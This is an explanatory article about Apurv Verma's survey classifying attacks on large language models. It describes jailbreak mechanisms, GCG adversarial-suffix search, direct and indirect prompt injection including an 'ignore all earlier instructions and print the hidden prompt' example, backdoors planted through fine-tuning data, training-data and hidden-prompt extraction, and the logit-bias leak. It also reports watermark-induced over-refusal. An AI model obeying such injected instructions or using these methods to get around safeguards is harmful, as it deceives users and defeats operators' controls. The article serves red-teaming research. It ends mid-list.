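# Apurv Verma on threat models for red-teaming large language models

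## Apurv Verma, his research and the survey

Apurv Verma is an applied machine-learning researcher who works on the safety and reliability of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He and nine co-authors wrote *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the ways people attack such models. The survey sorts attacks by how much access to a system the attacker needs, from typing a message to tampering with the training data. Verma spent several years at Amazon, but he worked on the survey while at Bloomberg. Its authors come from Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT).

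### How a language model is built and used

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software then picks one.

The survey divides the life of a model into phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. This teaches it language but does not make it good at following requests. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. The next phase is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Developers rely on these two phases to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The last phase is deployment, when a company puts the model into a product.

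Users reach the model through a prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Programmers reach it through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send prompts and adjust settings that a chat window hides. Many products also use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt so the model can use material that wasn't in its training data. In these products, the model is one component among search indexes, filters and outside tools. Verma and his co-authors therefore want testers to examine the whole application.

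### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary to find unknown failures. The practice comes from the US military, which ran Cold War simulations in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. A red team attacked while a blue team defended and closed the gaps. Computer security and airport security adopted the method, and AI developers followed. A competition at the hacker conference DEF CON and a US executive order, both in 2023, helped make it widely known.

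Developers can predict fairly well that a better language model will be better at guessing the next word, but not which abilities and outputs will come with that, because so many tasks amount to guessing the next word. Verma and colleagues give this as a reason for red-teaming. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a score, covers only the failures its makers thought of. The survey uses a comparison from software engineering, in which running a benchmark is like running the existing tests and red-teaming is like discovering a bug and writing a new test for it. A red team that finds one way to break a model shows that the failure exists but usually learns little about how common it is.

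What counts as a failure also depends on the use. An invented detail may help a novelist but harm a patient. The survey advises practitioners to start from general lists of risks and add those specific to their field. Its example for law is whether a citation is "on point", meaning that the cited case supports the claim. Verma later wrote a paper on this question.

### Fairness research at Amazon

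According to his profile on the recruiting site Weekday, Apurv Verma earned a master's degree at the Georgia Institute of Technology and then worked at Amazon as an applied scientist from 2017 to 2023. The profile is partly out of date, so these years are approximate. His earliest papers listed in the dblp bibliography date from 2016 to 2018 and deal with how opinions and events spread through networks. By 2022 he was publishing on fairness from Amazon's Alexa AI group.

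One of those papers, *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity* (Krishna, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), starts from the idea that if changing only the gendered part of an input changes a classifier's answer, gender is influencing that answer. It measures this influence as P = wᵀJv. J is a matrix whose entry for class k and input feature i is |∂f_k/∂x_i|, the rate at which the probability of class k changes when feature i changes slightly. The weights w average over the classes, and the weights v pick out the features that carry information about the protected attribute, here gender. A smaller P suggests a fairer model.

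Two theorems connect P to older definitions of fairness. If the output does not depend on the protected features at all, every slope that v selects is zero, and so is P. If the classifier treats similar inputs similarly, meaning that outputs never move more than L times as far as inputs, then no slope exceeds L and neither does their average. The converse of each theorem fails, so a low P does not prove fairness. A model can pick up gender from a word like "volleyball" that appears on no list of gendered words. To address this, Krishna and colleagues trained a second classifier to guess gender from the text and used its slopes to set v. They then asked people whether the outputs of two classifiers looked biased, one that assigned occupations to short biographies and one that flagged toxic Wikipedia comments. P matched the human judgements significantly better than an existing measure based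 on counterfactual fairness.

In a companion paper, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022), Umang Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias in distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. They adjusted the large model's probabilities and added training text with the gender roles reversed. The small model's writing then linked professions to gender much less, but classifiers built on it became no fairer, which shows that improving one measure of bias may not improve another.

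In 2023 the Amazon group also gave a conference presentation, *Incorporating Fairness in Large Scale NLU Systems* (Gupta, Bauer and colleagues), on where fairness work belongs in a language-understanding system such as a voice assistant. It covered three stages: choosing or building the large model, turning it into a smaller one for a particular task, and deploying the smaller model. The survey arranges attacks by a similar sequence of stages, though there is no evidence that Verma took the idea from the presentation.

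The other 2023 paper concerns programs that make pictures from text. The prompt "an elephant and a bird flying", for example, leaves unclear whether the elephant is flying too. In the paper's preprint, *Is the Elephant Flying?*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022) collected 1,200 ambiguous prompts with 4,690 possible readings. Of these prompts, 355 left out details such as the gender of a doctor or a nurse, which a program may fill in with stereotypes. The researchers had a language model first ask the user a clarifying question and add the answer to the prompt. The resulting pictures fitted the user's intention better, according to both human raters and automatic scoring.

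Verma was also the first-named editor of the proceedings of TrustNLP 2022, a workshop on trustworthy language technology that Amazon's Alexa team helped organise. According to Amazon Science's *Workshops on trustworthy NLP help build community*, Ethan Perez of the AI company Anthropic argued on a panel at the workshop for red-teaming large language models and for using existing models to find new weaknesses.

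### Bloomberg, NJIT and legal AI

By the time the survey appeared in July 2024, Verma was at Bloomberg and also affiliated with NJIT, where his co-author NhatHai Phan works. The latest dated evidence of his position comes from an August 2026 workshop paper, *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma 2026), which gives both affiliations, and from *Apurv*, his profile on the model- and paper-sharing site Hugging Face, which listed Bloomberg that September. His exact role at NJIT is uncertain, as is whether he still held both posts in December 2026.

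He has worked on legal research tools at Bloomberg. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model can replace human experts in grading such tools, and compared two retrieval systems on 117 real legal queries. The best judge, GPT-4o, matched the human grade exactly only 56% of the time, but its ranking of answers followed the human ranking fairly closely (a correlation of 0.73).

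The 2026 paper studies a legal risk that the survey gave as an example. Verma took real citations from court documents, corrupted some of them, and asked fourteen model configurations whether each citation supported its claim. The models caught 93–100% of the errors when he substituted an unrelated case, but when he changed only the page number, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in legal briefs. For about two-thirds of the page errors it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. With a stricter prompt, the models caught more errors but also rejected more sound citations. The newest models tested were of the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so later models may already do better.

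### Watermarks and safety training

Verma's main safety research since the survey concerns watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's text that software can detect but readers cannot see. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) asked whether adding such a pattern disturbs what safety training has taught a model. They posted the study in June 2025 and published a journal version in 2026.

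They tested two watermarking schemes. In the first, KGW, a keyed function of the preceding tokens splits the vocabulary into a green and a red list at every step, and the software raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount. A detector then counts the green tokens in a text of T tokens and computes z = (green tokens − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T), where γ is the share expected to be green by chance. A large z points to a watermark. The second scheme, Gumbel, leaves the scores unchanged and replaces the random choice of token with one that a secret key determines. Averaged over all keys, each token keeps the probability the model gave it.

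KGW ignores meaning when it splits words into green and red lists, so the words a model needs for a refusal can land on the red list while "detonate" lands on the green one. It is more surprising that Gumbel also did damage, given its guarantee. The authors attribute this to the use of a fixed key, which narrows the randomness of any actual run even though the average over keys is right.

The study covered seven models with up to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Truthfulness fell under both schemes in all four of the models the authors examined most closely, and it fell further under KGW. On safety the models went in different directions:

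- **Qwen2-7B became more permissive.** It refused fewer harmless requests (down 7.0% with KGW and 9.1% with Gumbel) and gave more unsafe answers (up 1.2% and 3.9%). The authors call this pattern guard attenuation.
- **Phi-3-Mini became more timid.** It gave fewer unsafe answers, but only because it refused far more often, including harmless questions such as how to "kill" a Python process, which just means stopping a program. The study puts the over-refusal effect at 14.2% with KGW and 43.5% with Gumbel, and the authors call it guard amplification.

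A safety score alone would have made the watermark look like an improvement for Phi-3-Mini. The size of the effects depends on the settings. The authors ran the main tests at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the choice of tokens more random than in most products. They saw appreciable damage above 0.6 and put typical practice at around 0.7, so ordinary products are near the lower end of the affected range.

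Their remedy, Alignment Resampling, generates several watermarked answers and keeps the one rated highest by a separate reward model, which is trained to score answers. Picking the most fluent answer does not work, because fluency was only weakly related to safety and truthfulness. The Gumbel scheme produces the same answer every time with a fixed key, so they had to loosen it first, and the loosened version loses the exact guarantee about probabilities.

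A few answers are enough to make up for the watermark. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the watermark lowers their average by ε. The better of two answers scores on average σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, above the mean, so two are enough whenever ε is smaller than that. The general bound on the gain over the unwatermarked model is C√(log n) − ε for n answers and some constant C, so it grows very slowly with n. In the experiments, two to four answers brought truthfulness and safety back to roughly the original level or above it. Detection was hardly affected, and the largest rise in missed watermarks was from 6.1% to 7.6%, in Qwen2.5-14B with KGW.

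The claim "above the original level" compares the best of several watermarked answers with a single unwatermarked one, and choosing the best of several would improve an unwatermarked model too. The result shows that developers can recover the lost safety with extra computation, but not that the watermark has stopped doing harm. The study is also relevant to the survey because a watermark changes how a running model picks its tokens, which is one of the points of attack in the survey's threat model. Here a well-meant change at that point was enough to weaken some models' refusals.

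### Publication and reception of the survey

The survey first appeared as a preprint on 20 July 2024. Verma and colleagues published a heavily revised version in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2025 and posted an updated version to the preprint server arXiv on 10 July 2025.

They also keep a companion list of papers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and readers can propose additions. Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome Red-Teaming LLMs* (2024), an index page for the list, recorded 28 stars (users' bookmarks) and 3 copies on 16 August 2025, and listed two other link collections that included it. That is a modest following, although stars are a poor measure of how often researchers cite the survey.

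Links to the paper have led to both the old and new versions. Readers should check which one they have, because the authors changed their classification of attacks between the two.

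## The threat model and how it classifies attacks

Both versions of the survey use the same threat model. A threat model describes where an attacker can get into a system, what the attacker can do there and what the attacker wants. Verma and colleagues list five entry points, ordered by how much of the system the attacker needs access to. This is also roughly the reverse of the order in which a model is developed, from the finished product back to the training data.

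### Five entry points and four goals

To see how the entry points differ, suppose a law firm has a research tool that searches court opinions and the firm's memos, passes the best matches to a language model, and gives the lawyer a draft answer with citations.

1. **Application input.** The attacker has only the box where lawyers type their questions. The product inserts each question into a longer prompt that the lawyer can't see or edit. A user might still talk the model into revealing that hidden prompt, or into citing a case that doesn't exist.
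2. **Programming interface.** The attacker can write software that sends the model thousands of prompts and changes the settings that affect how it picks tokens. The survey also puts two neighbouring things here. One is proxy models, which are other models an attacker can practise on. The other is stored embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search index uses to represent the meaning of documents. Someone who got hold of the firm's embeddings might reconstruct a confidential memo from them.
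3. **In-context data.** This is whatever the model reads besides the question, such as retrieved documents, worked examples and descriptions of tools. An attacker who has never logged in could hide a sentence in a public court filing that tells any AI reading it to describe a certain precedent as overruled. A lawyer then asks an honest question, the search finds the filing, and the model repeats the lie.
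4. **Model internals.** The attacker can reach the running model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An administrator could add a fixed pattern to the activations, the intermediate values the model computes for each token, and weaken its refusals without changing a single weight.
5. **Training process.** A contractor who prepares fine-tuning examples for the firm could slip in some where a certain company's name always comes with a favourable legal conclusion. The model would behave normally until somebody mentioned the company.

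Verma and colleagues also include side channels, which leak information through ordinary design choices. For example, developers usually remove duplicates from training data, and an attacker who knows this can sometimes work out whether a particular document was in it.

Possible attackers include hobbyists, ordinary users, members of the red team itself, and intelligence agencies. In the preprint, Verma and colleagues expect attacks on model internals and training to come mostly from insiders or states, because few others have access to them. A company that mainly fears a hostile journalist should look first at the application input, which anyone can use.

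Verma and his coauthors sort the attacker's goals into four kinds, extending a 2018 scheme by Papernot and colleagues. Stealing the assistant's hidden prompt or the model's weights is an attack on confidentiality, because these are the owner's secrets. Recovering a client's details is an attack on privacy. Getting the assistant to cite an invented precedent is an attack on integrity, which covers both harmful and incorrect output. Flooding the assistant with requests until the firm hits its usage limit is an attack on availability.

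An attacker can pursue the same goal through different entry points. A false precedent could come from a user's prompt, a planted filing or a corrupted training set, and the firm would have to fix something different in each case. This is the main reason the survey doesn't sort attacks by goal.

### The sorting rule and the case for it

Many attacks need more access at one time than at another. Verma and colleagues therefore separate the planning of an attack from its execution and class it by the highest access it needs in either phase. If the levels run from 1 for application input to 5 for the training process, the rule is:

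level of an attack = max(level needed for planning, level needed for execution)

Planting the contractor's backdoor requires level 5 access, while triggering it requires only level 1, since anyone can type the company's name. It is therefore classified as a training attack. The rule works well here because the firm would have to look for the problem in its training data or the finished model, and blocking odd prompts would do little good.

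The journal version groups the first two entry points as direct attacks. In-context data corresponds to infusion attacks, model internals to inference attacks and the training process to training attacks. The survey separates inference attacks from training attacks by the computation they involve. Running a model takes a forward pass, which turns an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how small changes to the weights would alter the result. An inference attack interferes only with the forward pass. An attack that needs the backward pass counts as a training attack, even if the attacker uses that pass to improve a prompt without changing the weights.

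Sorting attacks by entry point tells defenders what an attacker must already have, so they can concentrate on the points they have left exposed. Many earlier surveys sorted attacks by the harm they cause, such as hate speech or leaked personal data. Verma and colleagues think this suits a policymaker who wants to know whether a model is ready for release, but it doesn't show an engineer which part of the system failed. Other surveys sorted attacks by technique, such as manual or automatic. Verma and colleagues say these schemes miss differences between attacks and don't come with a threat model.

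That is a good argument for someone in the law firm's position. A firm that rents its model can do little about pre-training but a lot about which documents its assistant reads. The argument is weaker for attacks that are hard to invent but easy to copy. Some researchers use full access to a model to search for a prompt that breaks it. The survey classes these searches as training attacks, but notes that an attacker could publish the resulting prompts for others to use. The class would then reflect the access needed to discover the attack, even though anyone who can type a question into the firm's assistant could try it.

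### Other ways of sorting attacks

Verma and colleagues consider a 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues the closest to their own. That paper uses four categories: brute force, brute force with help from AI, algorithmic search, and targeted attacks, which are deliberately aimed at one part of a model. The first three describe how a red team finds its attacks, and only the last concerns which part of the model is attacked. Verma's survey in effect subdivides that last category.

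Security practitioners have their own lists, including MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP top ten. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which Verma and colleagues describe as 14 strategies seen mainly from a security researcher's point of view. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, lists the ten main risks in applications built on language models. Its 2025 list mixes different kinds of item, since prompt injection is a technique, the supply chain is an entry point and misinformation is a harm. That works for a checklist, but one incident can easily match several items.

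The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes an approach closer to the survey's. It considers the stage of the model's life at which an attack happens, along with the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), which cross-checks its scheme against all three of these lists, takes this further by recording the stage, the security objective, the attacker's capability, the mechanism and the layer of defence separately. It therefore doesn't have to choose between sorting by access, harm or technique. However, it doesn't place each attack in a single category, which is what a reader of a long survey mostly wants.

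### From six groups to four

The preprint had six groups of attacks. The journal version has four classes and one leftover:

| Preprint (2024) | Journal version (2025) |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak attacks | Part of direct attacks |
| Direct attacks | Direct attacks |
| Infusion attacks | Infusion attacks |
| Inference-time attacks | Inference attacks |
| Training-time attacks: backdoors, alignment erasure, gradient-based attacks | Training attacks: data-centric and model-centric |
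| Compound systems attacks | A section of text outside the four classes |

Merging jailbreaks into direct attacks makes the scheme simpler but blurs a distinction that matters to the law firm. The preprint kept the two apart because the programming interface gives an attacker more access than a chat box does and takes some programming skill to use. The direct class now ranges from role-playing prompts to the mathematical extraction of part of a model's weights.

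The journal version divides training attacks better than the preprint did. In the preprint, Verma and colleagues wrote that a training-time attacker has the weights, the training procedure and enough computing power to use them. In the journal version, they recognise that someone can poison training data without access to the model, and they call such attacks data-centric. Model-centric attacks still need the weights. They also moved "alignment erasure", in which fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training, to the data-centric group and renamed it "harmful fine-tuning".

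Compound systems are products in which several models and tools work together. The paper depicts them as several interacting copies of its entry-point diagram, so an attack may pass through more than one entry point. Suppose the legal assistant reads a planted instruction, copies it into a memo and emails the memo to another firm, whose assistant then reads it. Each step has a class, but the chain that causes the damage doesn't, so it makes sense that the journal version discusses these attacks without giving them a class of their own. The companion reading list also changed. An older Ecosyste.ms index of the list shows separate headings for jailbreaks and training-time attacks, while a later one shows only the four classes, with no heading for compound systems.

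### Cases that test the rule

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Because the search needs the backward pass, running it on the target model is a training attack. An attacker can also run it on a freely available model and paste the resulting string into a commercial one. The survey reasonably considers only access to the target, so it calls this a direct attack, since the attacker never reaches the commercial model's weights.

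Verma and colleagues don't apply this consistently, though. They list a method as transferable, and therefore as direct, if its inventors thoroughly tested whether its prompts work on other models. They list similar methods without such tests as training attacks, though they concede that the two kinds are fundamentally quite similar. So a new experiment could move an attack from one class to another without any change to the attack itself.

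Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could predict when Wikipedia's regular snapshot would copy a given page, and so tamper with the page at the right time. The journal version of the survey discusses this attack under both infusion and training. The attacker does the same thing in both cases, and needs no more access than any Wikipedia editor has. It counts as a training attack if the model learns from the page in pre-training, and as an infusion attack if the model retrieves the page to answer a question.

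The survey is inconsistent about which entry point a tool belongs to, so its threat model can't settle how to classify attacks through compromised tools. The preprint classifies an attack through compromised functions as a direct attack. Its diagram, however, groups tools with in-context data, and the journal version's recommendations discuss compromised tools as a source of infusion attacks. Infusion seems the better category when the harm comes from text that the tool returns to the model. If an attacker takes over a tool's code and deletes a firm's files, the language model may play no part, and the survey excludes ordinary software exploits from its scope.

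The survey seems to break its own rule by listing many-shot jailbreaking under infusion, which includes attacks through worked examples. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant obeys harmful requests, and the model tends to continue the pattern. A user can paste these exchanges into a chat box, so the highest access the attack needs is the application input, which would make it a direct attack. Infusion would be the right category only if the product took its examples from a separate store and the attacker tampered with that store.

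Fine-tuning through a commercial interface is the most awkward case. Some companies let customers upload pairs of prompts and answers and choose how long to train a model on them. Customers never see the weights, but the training changes the model's behaviour and can remove much of its safety training. This can happen by accident, even with harmless data. Under the rule, deliberate misuse of this service is a training attack. But the attacker needs only an account and some examples, whereas the preprint describes such attacks as likely to come mainly from insiders and states.

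Most of these difficulties have the same cause. "Level of access" covers both the part of the system an attack affects and the permission an attacker needs to reach it. Reaching deeper parts usually takes more permission, but a public web page can end up in the training data, and a paying customer can alter the weights. Planting a court filing takes less permission than an API account, yet the survey ranks it higher. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* avoids the problem by listing fine-tuning access, insider access and permission to write to the retrieved documents as separate capabilities. A team using the four classes could similarly note who can carry out each attack.

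### Prompt injection and other disputed terms

Suppose a user of the legal assistant types an order to ignore all earlier instructions and print the hidden prompt. Verma and colleagues call this direct prompt injection and treat it as a jailbreak, because their definition of jailbreaking includes bypassing an application's instructions. If the assistant instead retrieves a court filing that contains the same order, they call it indirect prompt injection and class it as an infusion attack.

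Other papers define prompt injection and jailbreaks differently. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) attributes prompt injection to a third party and jailbreaks to the user, so the typed order would count only as a jailbreak. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, likewise describe prompt injection as an attack through external data. A report that a product "resists prompt injection" can therefore mean two different things, depending on the definition used.

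The distinction matters because it changes who the attacker is. A user who types the order is the attacker, and the firm can close the account, but when the order is planted, the user is the victim and the attacker may be a stranger. In both cases, the model receives a single sequence of tokens with no reliable mark of which parts are commands. Greshake and colleagues made this point in 2023, arguing that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions.

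The term "inference attack" is even more confusing. Verma and colleagues use it for interfering with the internals of a running model, which requires the weights. Iyer and colleagues use "inference-time attack" to mean nearly the opposite, an attack that goes through the input interface and doesn't need the weights. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) uses "inference attack" for extracting private information, such as whether a document was in the training data, which Verma and colleagues class as a direct attack.

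### Later taxonomies

Later surveys have tended to build their own schemes instead of adopting this one. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) divides attacks into training, inference and service deployment phases. It puts backdoors under training, as Verma and colleagues do, but without using a rule about planning and execution.

*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 papers on attacks through prompts and defences against them, offers the clearest alternative to giving each attack one class. It also starts from access, separating attacks through a model's public interface from those that use its internal workings, but then gives each method every label that applies, because a single label would hide combinations. This suits GCG, which combines a search inside one model with an attack on another. However, *SoK* lists malicious fine-tuning under access to model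 internals, so a customer who fine-tunes through a commercial interface fits its scheme no better than the survey's.

Iyer and colleagues class GCG by the odd-looking string it produces, which gets past input filters, and not by the access needed to find that string, as the highest-access rule would. Their grid has four goals, such as bypassing safety training or disrupting the service, and six techniques, each defined by the layer of defence it gets around. It covers attacks from 932 papers but leaves out training attacks.

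Iyer and colleagues used the grid to check the coverage of three widely used benchmarks. Together, the benchmarks covered at most 6 of its 24 cells, and the one for harmful requests shared no cells with the two for agents. They also found that two people classifying the same 115 attacks chose the same cell 86.1% of the time. The survey reports no similar check of agreement for its four classes, and the cases above suggest that careful readers would sometimes disagree about which class an attack belongs to.

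*Against The Achilles' Heel*, another survey of red-teaming, criticizes earlier work for using coarse categories that ignore specific strategies. That criticism would apply to the direct class in Verma's survey, though the survey does subdivide it. Newer work classifies attacks in finer detail. PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections presented in *SoK* (2026), has six classes based on how an attacker constructs the injected text. It is mainly meant to guide automated red-teaming, so that a program generates attacks of every class and developers can train models against all of them. The six classes are an approximation, and their frequencies reflect public datasets, which may differ from what real attackers do. A tester of the legal assistant could use the entry points in Verma's survey to decide where to plant a false instruction, and PIAtlas to decide how to word it.

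## Attacks on finished models and attacks on training

Every class of attack in the survey exploits some feature of how developers train or run a model. Most of the experiments that Verma and colleagues cite date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that companies have since replaced, so their success rates don't describe current models. However, many of the weaknesses that those attacks exploited have turned up again in newer models.

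### Why jailbreaks work

The survey's explanation of jailbreaks comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who blame two flaws in safety training.

Some attacks exploit competing objectives. A developer trains the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. Suppose a user makes a harmful request and tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Training has discouraged the model from refusing harmless instructions like that, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such a phrase. When Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

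The other is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a form that its safety training didn't cover. GPT-4 and Claude had learned to read Base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and they answered some encoded requests that they refused in plain English. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to combinations, with the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together because the combination is less like anything in the safety training.

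Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 with attacks based on the two flaws. The attacks worked on over 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 from the developers' own red-teaming. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, even if it was incorrect, so the figure is a better measure of how often the models failed to refuse than of how dangerous their answers were.

The survey also describes HackAPrompt, a competition reported by Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*. More than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against GPT-3, ChatGPT and FLAN-T5-XXL. In each of ten challenges, the model had a task such as translation, and competitors tried to make it print a fixed phrase or reveal a secret key. They solved nine challenges within days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis. Of the prompts people tried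 in the practice area, 7.7% worked, compared with 83.2% of those they chose to submit. The competition shows that users could override an application's instructions, but the target phrase was harmless, and getting past safety training may be harder.

Overriding a model's instructions can do damage when the model controls other software. In 2023 Pelrine and colleagues attacked a fictional food-delivery service that ran on GPT-4. They got it to list its internal functions and then to put unchecked user text into a database query, a common way to break into a database.

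*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a later competition on AI agents, models that can use tools such as a shopping site or a medical-records system. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times, and more than 62,000 of the attacks succeeded. Attackers eventually got every model to break its rules for every behaviour they targeted.

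Verma and colleagues wrote in their preprint that providers had patched most of the jailbreak prompts it described. That may well be true of the exact wording, but common successful attacks in 2025 still included text disguised as the developer's instructions or the model's own reasoning, which exploits the same tendency to follow instructions.

Wei and colleagues predicted that making models larger would not solve the problem, because size does not resolve conflicting aims and a more capable model may understand even more kinds of request that safety training missed. The 2025 results mostly fit this prediction. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack, and capability had little consistent connection with resistance. The Claude models were the hardest to break, though, so developers can evidently make models more resistant.

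### Whether attacks transfer from open to closed models

The main test of whether attacks carry over from open models, whose weights anyone can download, to commercial ones is GCG, the search for a string of tokens that breaks a model. It takes a harmful request x and an added string s, and looks for tokens that make the model likely to begin its answer with an agreement y. It does so by minimising

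L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

There are too many strings to try them all, so the program uses the slope of L to find promising single-token swaps, tests a batch, keeps the best and repeats. Once a model has started to agree, it tends to continue, so GCG automates an attack on competing objectives.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for strings that worked on many requests and several open models at once. The same strings succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

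Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tried the strings on 13 open models. They subtracted the success rate without the string from the rate with it, so that requests the model would have answered anyway didn't count. Transfer was inconsistent. The average gain was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B and Starling-7B-β, which their developers had trained for safety using preferences between answers. Strings didn't transfer reliably even between the two sizes of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. They claim only that GCG rarely finds transferable strings, not that none exist.

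The survey's journal version casts doubt on whether attacks transfer between models, but its recommendations refer to the "demonstrated success" of transfer from open to commercial models. The reference given for the doubt leads, apparently by mistake, to a survey of watermarking.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the reason some strings transfer. They generated 10,000 strings for each of four open models with up to 13 billion parameters. For each model they also computed a refusal direction, an idea from a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues:

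v = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

If a string changes the model's activation from a to a′, its push away from the refusal direction v is a·v − a′·v. Strings with a large push transferred best, and requests that barely activated the refusal direction before the string was added were the easiest to get through. Similarity in meaning between two requests hardly helped predict whether a string that worked on one would work on the other.

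Attacks also transfer better from strongly protected models to weaker ones than the other way round. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, took successful attacks from a public competition and reran them on all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44–81% of the time on the others. Of those that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These attacks were hidden instructions like those in infusion attacks, whereas most GCG strings are gibberish. Even so, Ball and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and the weaker Qwen-2.5. Practising on a weakly protected open model is therefore a poor way to prepare an attack on a strong closed one. It worked better in 2023, when some closed models were weak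 too.

### Extracting training data and hidden prompts

A language model can memorise parts of its training data word for word. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2 and picked out the passages it had probably memorised. Later researchers improved the selection by comparing how well the model predicts a passage with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it. If the model easily predicts a passage that hardly compresses, it has probably seen the passage before.

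Nasr and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a word endlessly, eventually stopped repeating it and produced training data, including personal information. OpenAI responded by making such requests a breach of its terms of service. Nasr and colleagues noted that stopping one exploit doesn't remove the underlying vulnerability.

Membership inference has a narrower aim, to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that such attacks often did no better than guessing. Training sets are enormous, and a text outside them may closely resemble one inside. Verma and colleagues also cite successes, including one by Meeus and colleagues with whole documents. Some successes may come from other differences between the texts inside and outside the training data. If all the outside texts are newer, for example, an attack can do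 well by recognising their age. If a law firm runs such a test on its own memos and finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the memos weren't in the training data.

Attackers may also want an application's hidden prompt. Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's next-token probabilities contain traces of it. For instance, "deduction" would be slightly more likely after a hidden instruction about tax law than after one about cooking, even if that word doesn't appear in the answer. They trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from these probabilities, and larger target models were no harder to attack. The method works best when the attacker can see the probability of every token, which a provider may not reveal.

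### The logit-bias leak

The model gives every token a score, called a logit, before software picks one. Some programming interfaces let customers add a number, called the logit bias, to a token's score to make that token more or less likely. Customers can also use this setting to calculate probabilities that the interface hides.

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. If the leading token scores z_max and token i scores z_i, then token i takes the lead once its bias exceeds the gap Δ_i = z_max − z_i. An attacker can find the gap by trying a bias, seeing whether token i wins and halving the remaining range each time. The gaps then give the probabilities:

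p_i = e^(−Δ_i) / Σ_j e^(−Δ_j)

The gaps are enough to determine the probabilities because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. For example, if there were only three tokens, with gaps of 0, ln 2 and ln 4, the terms would be 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and the probabilities would be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

Measuring every gap to a precision ε takes on the order of v log(1/ε) queries, where v is the size of the vocabulary. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues reduced this to the order of d log(1/ε), where d is the number of values in the model's last hidden layer. The model multiplies those d values by a fixed matrix to get all its scores, so a list of v scores contains only d independent numbers. An attacker who has learned the pattern the matrix imposes can calculate the rest from d scores. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a d of 4,096 and 20 queries per gap, the attack needs about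 82,000 queries instead of 2 million.

This limit on the scores is called the softmax bottleneck. It also lets an attacker recover the parameters of a model's last layer using only its API.

Verma and colleagues pass on three fixes from Finlayson and colleagues:

- **Hide the probabilities.** Customers can still recover them through logit bias, so this protects a model only as long as the queries cost too much. OpenAI appears to have relied on that cost, and the faster method makes it a weaker defence.
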